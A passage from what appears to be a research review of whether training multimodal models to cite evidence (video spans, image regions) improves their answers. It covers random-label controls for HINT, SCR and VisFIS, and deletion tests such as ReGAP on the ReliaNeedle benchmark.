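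EG-Reasoner's gains by question type also raise doubts. Counting only fully correct answers, it beat the base model by 4.3 points on questions about what is visible and by 31.4 points on questions about what would have happened otherwise. Better localisation should help most when the answer is on screen. The hypothetical questions depend more on inference, and perhaps on learning what kind of answer GPT-4o tends to write. Training also raised relaxed accuracy from 4.4% to 9.6% when the model was given no video. Most of EG-Reasoner's correct answers do need the video, but this test cannot show whether they need the cited part, because it removes the whole video.

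### Effects on answers in other studies

Researchers measured the separate effects of different evidence labels before large video language models existed. *TVQA+* (2019) added time spans and object boxes to multiple-choice questions about one-minute television clips with subtitles. A small neural network trained without these labels answered 68.3% of the validation questions correctly. Also training it to predict the spans raised accuracy to 71.4%, and adding the boxes raised it to 72.0%. Five runs of the final model had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, so the effect of the spans is probably real, but the effect of the boxes could be due to chance. On the larger TVQA dataset, span labels raised accuracy by 1.9 points on the validation questions and 0.6 on the test questions.

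The same paper tested how much better localisation could still improve the answers. The final model's spans had a mean IoU of only 32%, but giving it the correct spans at test time raised its accuracy from 72.6% to just 73.3%. Subtitles may be one reason, since a version that used them without any video was 68% accurate on the test set.

Recent studies have found a similar imbalance. For VideoTemp-o3, Liu and colleagues compared SFT with and without examples of temporal grounding. *RSVideo* (2026), a study of satellite and aerial video, started with a model already trained with an answer reward and added a reward for matching the time and place of the evidence. Xia and colleagues trained SER with and without a second model as judge. The table lists these results alongside those for EG-Reasoner.

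| Study | Evidence signal added | Change in answer accuracy (points) | Change in localisation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Strict and soft evidence reward | +6.5 | +22.1 (temporal F1) |
| Liu and colleagues | Grounding examples in SFT | +1.1 | +16.5 (mean IoU) |
| Xia and colleagues | Judge's reward | +1.6 | +18.3 (box IoU) |
| *RSVideo* | Reward for time and place | +1.95 | +4.2 (temporal score) |

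These localisation measures use different scales, but citations improved much more than answers in every case. Models may already have been able to answer many of the questions without locating the labelled moment, which would explain the difference. The evidence signal did not lower accuracy in any of these four comparisons.

*RSVideo* also tested a reward for cutting out irrelevant background, in place of the reward for time and place. Accuracy rose by 2.2 points, slightly more than with the time-and-place reward, but the temporal score rose by only 0.9. Teaching a model to ignore distractions may improve accuracy as much as teaching it to cite the correct time.

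Answer and evidence rewards can also reinforce each other. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a model learns from questions about simulated worlds. Rewarding only its answers lowered its localisation score by 5.7 points and also made its answers less accurate. *VisionCoach* (2026) starts with rewards for format, time and place. Adding a reward for the answer raised accuracy from 56.9% to 58.5% and also improved localisation. The benefit is less surprising when the location is itself the answer, as in *TimeThink* (2026), where a reward for finding relevant moments during reasoning improved results on Charades-STA by 5.0%.

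### Separating citations from reasoning

Fine-tuning a model on reasoning that cites evidence usually also teaches it to reason at greater length, which alone may improve its answers. In *Chain-of-Frames*, Ghazanfari, Croce and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the citations from that of the reasoning. They built 164,186 training examples with reasoning that names individual frames, such as "Frame 12". For about 104,000 of these, a language model wrote the question and reasoning from captions of real videos. The rest came from templates filled in with the exact records of computer-generated videos. They trained one version of InternVL2.5-4B on the full reasoning, a second on the same text with the frame numbers replaced by phrases such as "in the video", and a third on only the answers.

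*Video Evidence to Reasoning* (Huang, Gao and Wei, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a method called Chain of Evidence, using the same base model. The table gives accuracy on five benchmarks. VSI-Bench covers spatial and numerical questions, Video-MME and MVBench test general video understanding, and VidHal and EventHallusion test whether models invent events.

| Variant | VSI-Bench | Video-MME | MVBench | VidHal | EventHallusion |
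|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.8 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 74.0 | 62.5 |
| Step-by-step prompt, no training | 33.5 | 54.7 | 71.5 | 77.0 | 67.4 |
| SFT on answers only | 31.8 | 54.5 | 73.4 | 64.1 | 57.7 |
| SFT on generic reasoning | 34.3 | 58.6 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 53.1 |
| SFT on frame-linked reasoning (Chain-of-Frames) | 36.9 | 59.7 | 76.1 | 79.2 | 71.2 |
| SFT with Chain of Evidence | 36.3 | 59.5 | 75.4 | 78.9 | 71.2 |
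| Chain of Evidence with reinforcement learning | 37.8 | 60.7 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 72.2 |

All twenty figures in the first four rows are identical in the two papers. Ghazanfari and colleagues published seven months earlier, and Huang, Gao and Wei do not cite them. Two separate sets of training runs would almost never match this closely, so the rows should count as one set of results, not as a replication.

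Frame numbers added between 1.1 and 2.6 points on the first four benchmarks. The difference on EventHallusion was 18.1 points, but much of it came from the prompt. The model trained on generic reasoning scored 53.1% when prompted to reason step by step and 62.5% with an ordinary prompt. Using the higher score reduces the difference to 8.7 points.

The prompt also explains the apparent harm from answer-only SFT. With an ordinary prompt, the answer-only model scored 73.6% on VidHal and 63.1% on EventHallusion, almost the same as the original model. Its scores fell to 64.1% and 57.7% only when it had to reason before answering, which was not part of its fine-tuning. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that training on answers alone damaged its ability to reason.

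The Chain of Evidence results are harder to interpret because the method changes the model as well as the labels. It adds a module that condenses the video frames into a short list of vectors suited to the question, and trains this module to give more weight to labelled key frames. The language model then writes the relevant times, brief reasoning and an answer. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether those times match the labels, whether the reasoning refers to the same times, and whether the answer is correct. This stage added 1.0 to 1.5 points on each benchmark. Huang, Gao and Wei did not run it with only the answer reward, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding evidence.

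*Chain-of-Frames* therefore gives the better estimate of what citations add to reasoning, and the effect is mostly small. Neither paper measured whether the cited frames were correct. Frame numbers might help a model recall what happened in each frame, or just keep events in order.

### A comparison in which cited reasoning lowered accuracy

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026), in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, found that training on evidence chains greatly reduced accuracy on CLEVRER, a set of computer-generated videos of colliding objects. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on a mixture of questions from CLEVRER and NExT-QA. One version learned to write a chain of steps, each with a small question, its answer, a time span and a box. The other learned to answer the same questions directly. On CLEVRER, the chain version answered 73.9% of test items correctly, compared with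 90.6% for the direct version. Most of these items asked whether one answer option was correct. A second pair of runs gave 75.8% and 90.3%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Poor labels are also unlikely to explain the result on CLEVRER, because a program derived the chains from the simulation's records. A more likely problem is that the training mixed two styles of reasoning. CLEVRER chains follow a series of logical operations, such as finding an object and then its collisions. A larger model that had seen the answers wrote the NExT-QA chains, and 92 of the 100 that one of the researchers checked only located and described things. A model trained only on CLEVRER chains scored 85.1%. The mixture lowered accuracy most on questions about what caused an event, to 64.8%, compared with 90.2% after training on CLEVRER chains alone and 97.0% for direct answers. However, the CLEVRER-only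 model had also seen twice as many CLEVRER chains, so style may not explain the whole difference.

Even 85.1% is below the score for direct answers. The citations may lower the score, or the written steps may, since an early mistake can carry through to the answer. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed a version that wrote the same steps without times and boxes, like the generic reasoning in *Chain-of-Frames*. Their results show that this kind of chain can lower a small model's score, but not that the evidence labels caused the drop.

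On NExT-QA, training with chains made no clear difference. Over two runs each, the models trained with chains chose the correct option for 63.7% and 64.2% of questions, and the direct models for 63.7% and 66.1%. The output format affected accuracy more than the training did. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy asked for a separate yes or no on each of the five options, instead of NExT-QA's usual single choice. The untrained model scored 59.5% with separate judgements and 73.0% in the usual format, so both kinds of training look helpful compared with the first score but harmful compared with the second.

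They also tested evidence rewards in reinforcement learning, starting from the model trained on CLEVRER chains. When they rewarded only the answer and the format, accuracy averaged 87.0% over three runs and box IoU averaged 66.0%. They then added rewards for matching the labelled boxes, for including steps that made the correct answer more likely, and for following the labelled chain. Over two runs, accuracy averaged 86.7% and box IoU 66.7%, so the added rewards brought no measurable improvement. SFT had already taught this model to draw accurate boxes, so it had less to gain than EG-Reasoner, whose base model was poor at locating evidence.

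Those repeated runs also show how easily an ablation can mislead. In the first pair, box IoU was 1.7 points higher with the extra rewards, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.1. But a second run of the simpler training, with the same reward, differed from the first by 1.5 points. The interval accounted for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. Huang et al. and Ghazanfari et al. report only one score for each version, so their differences of one or two points could also be due to chance. EG-Reasoner's 22-point rise in temporal F1 is much too large to be due to chance.

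Repeated runs would make these comparisons more reliable, but they would not show whether the answers used the cited evidence. Jin and colleagues found that training raised accuracy in temporal grounding by 9 to 20 points without making the predicted intervals depend more on the frames that showed the event. When Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy blacked out the boxes their models had cited, the answers worsened clearly more than under a matched control on CLEVRER, but hardly more on NExT-QA. The answers therefore depended more on the cited boxes on CLEVRER, even though training with chains had lowered accuracy most on that dataset.

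## Image question answering trained on random or irrelevant evidence

An ablation that removes the evidence labels removes both the information in them and an extra training term, which may affect accuracy regardless of what the labels contain. Researchers can separate these effects by keeping the term and making the labels wrong. If accuracy rises as much with random regions as with correct ones, the location information did not cause the gain. A group ran this experiment in 2020 on models that answer questions about still images. These models predate today's multimodal language models, but the result is still the best-known reason to doubt that evidence labels work as intended.

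### HINT, SCR and a test with changed answers

The usual model in this research is UpDn, a small network that takes vectors an object detector has produced from regions of the image, weights them by relevance to the question, and picks an answer from a fixed list. Such models often guess from the wording of the question. About 40% of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis", so a model can do quite well on them by giving that answer for any picture.

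The VQA-CPv2 dataset penalises this habit. Its creators grouped the questions in an existing dataset, VQAv2, by opening words and answer, then assigned each whole group to either training or testing. An answer that is common in training is therefore often rare in the test. UpDn scores about 63% on VQAv2 but about 40% on VQA-CPv2.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, tried to make answers depend on the regions that people use. Their human data came from an experiment in which people saw a blurred image and sharpened the parts they needed to answer a question. These attention maps covered about 6% of the dataset. HINT gives each region a human importance score

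s = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

where E_in and E_out are the average human attention inside and outside the region. It measures the region's importance to the model by the gradient, which is how much the score of the correct answer would change if the region's features changed slightly. For each pair of regions that the model and the human scores rank in opposite orders, the difference between the model's two importance values is added to the ordinary answer loss.

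HINT uses gradients because supervising the model's attention weights did not help. Attention supervision gave 39.4% accuracy on VQA-CPv2, compared with 39.5% for plain UpDn. A network can give a region a high attention weight and still ignore its content in later layers. When Selvaraju and colleagues masked regions one at a time, the effect on the answer correlated at 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights. HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 46.7% and slightly improved the score on VQAv2.

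Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, added a penalty for wrong answers. In one of their examples, a man is eating a banana, but the UpDn model answers "hot dog", which is more common in training. The banana region influences the scores for both "hot dog" and "banana". Their method, SCR, starts with a set of probably relevant objects and makes the most influential of them at least as important to the correct answer as any object outside the set. It then reduces that object's influence on wrong answers that outrank the correct one.

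SCR reached 49.5% when the relevant objects came from people's written explanations, 49.2% when they came from attention maps, and 48.5% when a program picked out objects named in the question or answer. The program's sets contained only a little over half the objects in the human-derived sets, so the small drop in score was an early sign that the exact choice of regions might not matter much.

### Random regions work as well as human ones

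Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reported gains of 8 to 10 points from HINT and SCR and asked whether better use of the image had caused them. They trained both methods with human importance scores and with three kinds of wrong scores. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human score from 1, so the regions people needed least ranked highest. For fixed random cues, they drew a random score for each region and kept it throughout training. For variable random cues, they drew new scores on every pass through the data, so the model could not learn a consistent wrong region.

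The table gives average accuracy over five runs, as a percentage.

| Cues used in training | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Fixed random | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Variable random | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |
| None (plain UpDn) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |

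On VQA-CPv2, the choice of cues changed either method's score by at most 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. On VQAv2, where the answers common in training are also common in the test set, every version did worse than plain UpDn. The original HINT paper reported a small improvement on VQAv2, but with the ordinary answer loss applied to the whole training set, whereas Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned only on questions with human cues, as in the VQA-CPv2 experiments.

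Their explanation is regularisation, which means anything in training that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Here it weakened the model's reliance on answers that were common in training. Suppose the answer is "no" for 70% of the yes-or-no questions in training but only 30% of those in the test. A model that always answers "no" scores 30% on the test. If a disruptive training term weakens this tendency until the model answers at random, it scores 50% without using the image any better. On a test where 70% of the answers are "no", the same change lowers its score from 70% to 50%.

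The breakdown by question type fits this account. In VQA-CPv2, "no" is the more common answer in the training set and "yes" in the test set. HINT with human cues raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 47.2% to 47.5% on questions whose answers were not yes, no or a number. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, although better use of the image should have helped on both training and test questions.

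A model can reach an above-chance score of 65% on this test without using the image. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, wrote a program that ignored the image and picked answers at random, favouring those that were rare in training for that type of question. It scored 83% on yes-or-no questions, higher than any published method they compared. They also criticised the common practice of choosing a model's settings using the VQA-CPv2 test set, which can favour settings that happen to reverse the usual answers.

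### A penalty without evidence labels

To test the regularisation explanation directly, Shrestha and colleagues replaced the evidence term with a penalty that contains no information about regions:

loss = BCE(p, a) + λ × BCE(p, 0).

Here p is the list of scores the model gives to the possible answers, a is the correct target, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual answer loss. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including that of the correct answer, and λ sets its weight. For a single answer with score p, this term is −log(1 − p), which is 2.30 at a score of 0.9 and 0.69 at 0.5. The penalty is therefore largest for the answers the model is most confident in, which probably include many it has learned to give by habit.

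This penalty, applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 to 48.9%, between the accuracies of HINT and SCR with human cues, but lowered accuracy on VQAv2 to 62.6%. The result also helps rule out another explanation for the gains from HINT and SCR, which Teney and colleagues had raised. The answers to questions with human attention maps are closer to those in the test set than the answers in the training set as a whole are, so fine-tuning on these questions might help whatever the cues. That could have contributed to the gains, but the penalty achieved a similar gain without selecting questions that had human cues.

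The human labels did have some effect. The HINT models with fixed and variable random cues were both right or both wrong on 96.9% of questions, while the model with human cues matched each of them on about 91%. On questions with answers other than yes, no or a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones. SCR with random cues made up the difference on yes-or-no questions, where guessing is easier. Correct labels may therefore have a small benefit that the overall scores don't show.

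The labels also made the models' important regions match the human ones slightly better. For HINT, the rank correlation between the model's importance scores and the human ones was 0.10 with human cues and about 0.05 with random ones. Even with human cues, for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the most influential region was not among the three that people found most relevant. The same model thus showed better agreement with the annotations and higher accuracy, but most of the accuracy gain did not require the better agreement.

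### VisFIS: labels whose content matters

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, argued that human labels could help if the training used them differently. Their method, VisFIS, trains a model on altered versions of the image as well as on the importance of each region. Let f(x) be the model's probabilities for the possible answers, and y the correct answer. The input x_e keeps only the regions marked as important, and x_u keeps only the others, with a constant vector replacing whatever is removed. The human importance scores are e, the model's are ẽ, and ẽ_u is the part of ẽ that belongs to unmarked regions. VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary answer loss:

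- **Sufficiency:** minimise cross-entropy(f(x_e), y). The model should find the correct answer from the marked regions alone. Given only the banana, it should still answer "banana".
- **Uncertainty:** minimise KL(uniform, f(x_u)). KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Without the banana, the model should spread its probability evenly over the possible answers.
- **Invariance:** minimise ‖ẽ_u‖₁, the sum of the absolute importance scores of unmarked regions. Changes to the background should not affect the answer.
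- **Alignment:** maximise cos(e, ẽ), the cosine similarity between the human and model importance scores.

Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on computer-generated scenes (CLEVR-XAI), photographs with generated questions (GQA), and photographs with human attention maps (VQA-HAT). For each dataset they made an ordinary test set and a shifted one with a different mix of question types and answers. They chose the training settings using ordinary validation data, which avoids one of the problems with VQA-CPv2. They also ran VisFIS with random labels and trained a version of UpDn, without human labels, to answer from random subsets of regions. The table gives UpDn's percent accuracy on the ordinary test before the slash and on the shifted test after it.

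| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4 / 36.8 | 51.8 / 31.8 | 37.5 / 28.8 |
| Random subsets of regions | 71.7 / 39.1 | 51.6 / 31.7 | 38.0 / 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 / 38.0 | 51.4 / 32.0 | 36.9 / 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 / 37.3 | 51.5 / 31.6 | 37.2 / 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human labels | 72.8 / 43.8 | 54.8 / 34.9 | 38.8 / 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random labels | 69.7 / 33.3 | 49.8 / 29.9 | 37.2 / 27.5 |

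VisFIS improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted tests, unlike the methods that Shrestha and colleagues examined. Its largest gain over training on random subsets was 4.7 points, on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test. HINT and SCR had little effect on these tests. With LXMERT, a stronger model pretrained on a large collection of images and text, VisFIS added only 1.1 points on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

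The control shows that the content of the labels matters, but the 10.5-point gap between human and random labels on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test overstates the value of human labels. Random labels harm the model because the sufficiency objective trains it to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. A fairer comparison is with random subsets, which gives the 4.7-point gain.

Ying and colleagues also randomised the labels for one objective at a time. Random sufficiency labels lowered shifted accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 43.8% to 36.7%, and random alignment labels lowered it to 39.6%. With random invariance labels it was 44.2%, so that objective's contribution did not depend on which regions people had marked. A method can therefore pass a random-label control as a whole even if some of its parts would work equally well with wrong labels.

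### Plausible explanations and accurate answers

Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.14, between a model's accuracy on CLEVR-XAI and the average plausibility of its explanations, measured as agreement with human importance scores. The correlation should be stronger if evidence labels work by making models use the same regions as people. VisFIS gave better answers than plain UpDn, but its explanations were less plausible, with an average score of 22.7 compared with 28.8.

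Individual answers showed a clearer pattern once faithfulness was taken into account. ERASER's two scores measured faithfulness by removing or isolating the important regions. Among the most faithful explanations, the most plausible accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time, and the least plausible about 12.5% of the time. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. This is a correlation across about 4 million predictions, so it does not prove that using the right regions caused the correct answers.

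They then tested whether "right for the right reason" metrics could predict a model's accuracy on shifted data. These metrics measure the model's accuracy when it receives only the marked regions, its confidence when it receives only unmarked ones, and how stable its answers are when unmarked regions change. Across many UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, ordinary accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three metrics gave 0.852 on models held out from the calculation, so they did not improve the prediction. Such metrics may still describe desirable behaviour, but a good score is weak evidence that a model will generalise.

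### Tests that require the evidence

Both the labels and the tests in this research have flaws that could hide a real benefit. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, examined the object detector output given to the models and found that only 30% of their GQA training questions had all the relevant objects present and correctly identified. If the detector mislabels a cow, training a model to rely on that region teaches it to link "cow" with the wrong description.

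They corrected the missing or mistaken objects in the training data, then tested on shifted questions for which the detector had supplied everything relevant. VisFIS raised UpDn's accuracy on these questions by 6.3 points, from 62.5% to 68.8%, compared with 1.7 points when trained on the uncorrected data. HINT gained 1.6 points with the corrected data but lost 1.1 without it, while SCR gained 1.8 points with it and 0.2 without it. On VQA-HAT, however, the corrections did not consistently help. Its questions often call for common sense, and its annotations identify relevant objects less precisely.

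In a second paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz asked whether the shifted tests require models to use the relevant regions. On a large shifted GQA test, UpDn answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but about two thirds of those answers did not rely properly on the relevant objects. VQA-CPv2 had the same problem. A method could therefore improve a model's use of evidence without raising its score, or the reverse. So Shrestha and colleagues' result is strong evidence that human cues did not cause most of the gain on VQA-CPv2, but weaker evidence that such cues are useless.

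Reich and Schultz built a test, GQA-AUG, in which guessing is much harder. They kept each question but changed the relevant object in the model's input, for instance from a cat to a dog, which changed the correct answer. UpDn's accuracy fell from 40.1% on the original questions to 16.3% on the altered ones, and it answered only 3.7% of the altered questions correctly without properly using the relevant objects. After training on data with corrected objects, it scored 64.4%. The correction supplied accurate visual content, not evidence labels, but the result shows that using the right region can matter a great deal when the test requires it.

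### The missing control in video studies

None of the video ablations described earlier uses random spans, but two recent studies include related controls. Shu and colleagues found that training on 20,000 examples with unchecked spans lowered evidence dependence, but those spans were of mixed quality, not random. Jin and colleagues use a matched control for the frames they edit, which is different from training on wrong intervals.

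EG-Reasoner's evidence reward raised answer accuracy by 6.5 points, but such gains are hard to explain without a control that uses random labels. This control would keep the videos, questions and answers but replace each piece of evidence with a random segment of the same video and that segment's caption. The model would still practise writing times and imitating captions. If its accuracy rose by the same 6.5 points, the location of the evidence could not be the cause. If the gain disappeared, the correct evidence would probably matter, although wrong labels can also do harm, as they did with VisFIS. Comparing the control with the existing version trained without an evidence reward would help show whether the random labels only removed the benefit or also did harm.

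The regularisation explanation may not apply directly to video. Much of the success of HINT and SCR came from a test that reversed the usual answers, which most video benchmarks do not do. But video models can gain from an evidence term in other ways without using the evidence, such as by practising the output format and the wording of reference answers. Training with random labels can test for these effects, but it cannot show whether a finished model's answer depends on the span it cites.

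## Deletion tests: does the answer depend on the cited evidence?

Deletion tests remove the evidence that a trained model cited and check whether its answer gets worse. Three papers from November 2026 applied these tests to models trained with evidence labels.

### Why a deletion needs a matched control

Cutting any part of a video can change a model's output. The model receives fewer frames, or frames with black areas that were rare in its training data, and it may lose background that helped it interpret the rest. Suppose a model gives the answer "garlic" a probability of 0.9 on the full cookery video and 0.6 after researchers cut the ten seconds it cited. To test whether the drop of 0.3 reflects dependence on those ten seconds, the researchers can cut ten seconds of washing up instead. If that also lowers the probability to 0.6, the cited seconds had no special role. If it lowers the probability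 only to 0.88, most of the original drop came from losing the cited evidence.

The washing-up cut is a matched control. It removes the same amount from the same video in the same way, so the two edited versions differ mainly in what the missing part showed. A random cut may remove something important, so researchers often average the results of several.

A negative result suggests that the answer came from a different part of the video than the one the model cited. For example, if the answer came from frames showing the garlic at 25 seconds but the model cited 70 to 80 seconds, deleting the cited segment does no harm, while a random cut sometimes removes the frames the model used.

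Judging the effect of training also requires a comparison with the base model. A trained model may depend on its cited spans, but less than it did before training.

### ReGAP, a measure for cited spans

Shu and colleagues call their measure the Reliance Gap, or ReGAP, and use it on multiple-choice questions. The model watches the full video, cites a span and chooses an option. The researchers then delete the cited span, run the model again and record the probability it now gives its original choice, correct or not. As a control, they repeat this with three random blocks of equal length from the rest of the video, deleting one at a time.

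They compare the probabilities on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). For each question,

c = logit(average p after random deletions) − logit(p after deleting the cited span)

and for the whole test,

ReGAP = average of c / average size of logit(p) on the full videos.

Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 on the full video, 0.8 on average after a random deletion and 0.5 after losing the cited span. Then

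c = logit(0.8) − logit(0.5) = 1.39 − 0 = 1.39

and, if this were the only question in the test,

ReGAP = 1.39 / logit(0.9) = 1.39 / 2.20 = 0.63.

If the random deletions had left the probability at 0.9, the score would have been 1. A score of 0 means deleting the cited span lowers the probability no more than deleting other footage does.

The division is needed because log-odds exaggerate small changes in very confident models. When a model's probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.99, its log-odds drop by 4.6, although it is still almost certain. The drop is only 1.9 for a fall from 0.87 to 0.5, which removes nearly all of the model's confidence. Training had made the span-citing models much more confident than their base models, so raw differences would have made them look more dependent on their evidence than they were.

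ReGAP needs no annotated spans because it deletes whatever the model cited. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct, so a model that misreads the cited frames and bases a wrong answer on them can still score well. Shu and colleagues therefore recommend reading ReGAP alongside accuracy and localisation.

### ReliaNeedle, where the evidence appears only once

Existing benchmarks are poorly suited to this test because models can often answer the questions without the annotated spans. Shu and colleagues deleted these spans from four benchmarks, including NExT-GQA and ReXTime. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still correctly answered about 90% of the questions it had previously got right, only slightly fewer than after random deletions. It could answer around 40% from the text alone, and for many of the others the remaining footage must have contained enough clues.

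The team built ReliaNeedle, a benchmark of 725 videos with one question each, to test models on questions that require specific evidence. For each video, they inserted a short clip of a person doing something into unrelated footage and wrote a question that only the clip could answer. One example is "What did the person do with the sandwich?", with the options "took", "ate", "put down" and "threw". The finished videos average 101 seconds and the inserted clips average 15 seconds.

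Two people reviewed 1,000 candidate questions, and the team dropped any that either rejected. It removed 197 questions for being badly posed, 46 because the clip shared content with the surrounding video, and 32 because people could answer them without the clip. With the clip deleted, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on questions it had previously got right fell below 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

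Because the team knew where the evidence was, they could check whether ReGAP behaved as it should. They kept Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers but replaced its cited spans with spans they chose. ReGAP was above 1 when the span matched the inserted clip, fell as they moved the span away, and became negative once the span covered only unrelated footage. It also fell when the span was too wide, or so narrow that deleting it left some evidence in the video.

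### Ten span-citing models and their base models

Shu and colleagues then tested ten publicly available models trained to cite spans. The first five in the table answer in one pass, and the others crop and rewatch parts of the video before answering. Nine use Qwen2.5-VL-7B as their base model, and Open-o3-Video-v2 uses Qwen3-VL-4B. A span counts as correct if its IoU with the inserted clip is at least 0.3. The flip gap, a simpler measure, is the percentage of answers that change when the cited span is deleted minus the percentage that change after a random deletion.

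| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correct spans (%) | ReGAP, all | ReGAP, correct spans | ReGAP, incorrect spans | Flip gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (base) | 57.2 | 46.0 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 24.4 |
| VisionCoach | 65.8 | 62.3 | 0.47 | 0.76 | −0.02 | 22.3 |
| VideoChat-R1.5 | 61.7 | 47.1 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.06 | 24.3 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 52.6 | 46.8 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.08 | 20.1 |
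| Open-o3-Video | 66.8 | 42.9 | 0.27 | 0.76 | −0.10 | 12.4 |
| Video-Thinker | 54.1 | 17.5 | −0.01 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.4 |
| Video-o3 | 67.3 | 64.7 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 30.1 |
| LOVE-R1 | 58.5 | 67.1 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 25.2 |
| Conan | 60.0 | 19.6 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 11.0 |
| VideoZoomer | 64.3 | 7.7 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B (base) | 57.4 | 55.5 | 0.71 | 1.03 | 0.32 | 45.3 |
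| Open-o3-Video-v2 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 30.4 |

Nine of the ten models had a lower ReGAP than their base model, and for eight of them the difference was too large to explain by the choice of questions. The exception, Video-o3, scored about the same as its base. Most of the models answered more questions correctly than their base models, and several located the evidence more often.

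Even when the cited span was correct, all ten models depended on it less than their base models depended on theirs, so poor localisation does not fully explain the lower scores. Open-o3-Video-v2, the clearest case, placed 77.4% of its spans correctly, compared with 55.5% for its base, but its ReGAP on correct spans was 0.65, compared with 1.03 for its base.

A model can score low on ReliaNeedle and still use the video. Only the inserted clip can answer the question, so a model that answers correctly much more often than chance must be using it. Open-o3-Video answered 66.8% of the questions correctly but cited the correct span for only 42.9%. Where it cited the wrong span, its ReGAP was slightly negative, so it probably answered from the inserted clip while citing another part of the video.

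The results for correct spans are harder to interpret. Shu and colleagues conclude that the trained models relied less on the segments they had located. But a span can count as correct without covering the whole clip, so deleting it can leave part of the clip in the video, and a more capable model may be able to answer from what is left. The models were also compared on different questions, because each located the evidence in different videos.

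Some spans that count as incorrect may still show the evidence. VideoZoomer's crops averaged 1.7 seconds, so even a crop entirely inside a 15-second clip would have an IoU of 0.11. Deleting that crop would leave most of the clip, which would also lower ReGAP. But short spans do not explain the overall pattern, because the base model's spans were also short, averaging 5.1 seconds, and ReGAP was unrelated to average span length across models.

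Results are more mixed on the flip gap, which does not depend on how confident a model is. Five of the ten models (Open-o3-Video, Video-Thinker, Conan, VideoZoomer and Open-o3-Video-v2) clearly depended on their spans less than their base models did. Four showed no clear change, and Video-o3 depended on its spans more, with a flip gap 5.7 points above its base. Both measures support the view that a model's answers and citations can improve without the model depending more on the evidence, but ReGAP provides more of the support for the claim that training usually reduces this dependence.

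The decline was also less consistent on ordinary footage. Video-Oasis combines questions from 14 existing benchmarks, excluding questions that models can solve without the visual content or its order in time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a ReGAP of only 0.09 on it, probably because ordinary videos offer more than one way to reach an answer. VideoChat-R1.5 scored 0.08, but LOVE-R1 scored 0.36. LOVE-R1 therefore depended on its cited spans more than its base model did on Video-Oasis, but less than its base model did on ReliaNeedle.

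Shu and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to training data in which the annotated spans are unnecessary, and they built a stricter training set, EviCe, to test that explanation.

### Open-o3-Video's own frame-removal test

On ReliaNeedle, Open-o3-Video was more accurate than its base model (66.8% compared with 57.2%), but its answers depended less on the evidence (a ReGAP of 0.27 compared with 0.60). Meng and colleagues, who developed the model, had obtained a more favourable result in their own deletion test. Performance fell more when they removed the frames that matched the model's evidence, and they concluded that the evidence was informative.

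The two results are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Meng and colleagues' finding is about which frames affect the trained model's answers. Shu and colleagues found the same tendency, with accuracy falling by 11.8 points when they deleted the model's cited window and by 0.5 after a random deletion. But they also tested the base model, which lost 14.2 points without its cited window and gained 1.4 after a random deletion. Open-o3-Video's answers depend on the frames it cites, but less than the base model's answers depend on the frames that model cites.

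How Shu and colleagues turned Open-o3-Video's citations into spans may have affected its score. The model cites single moments, often more than one. They deleted up to 10 seconds on either side of the first timestamp and ignored any later ones. If the model named an object early in its reasoning and cited the decisive moment afterwards, the test deleted the wrong part of the video.

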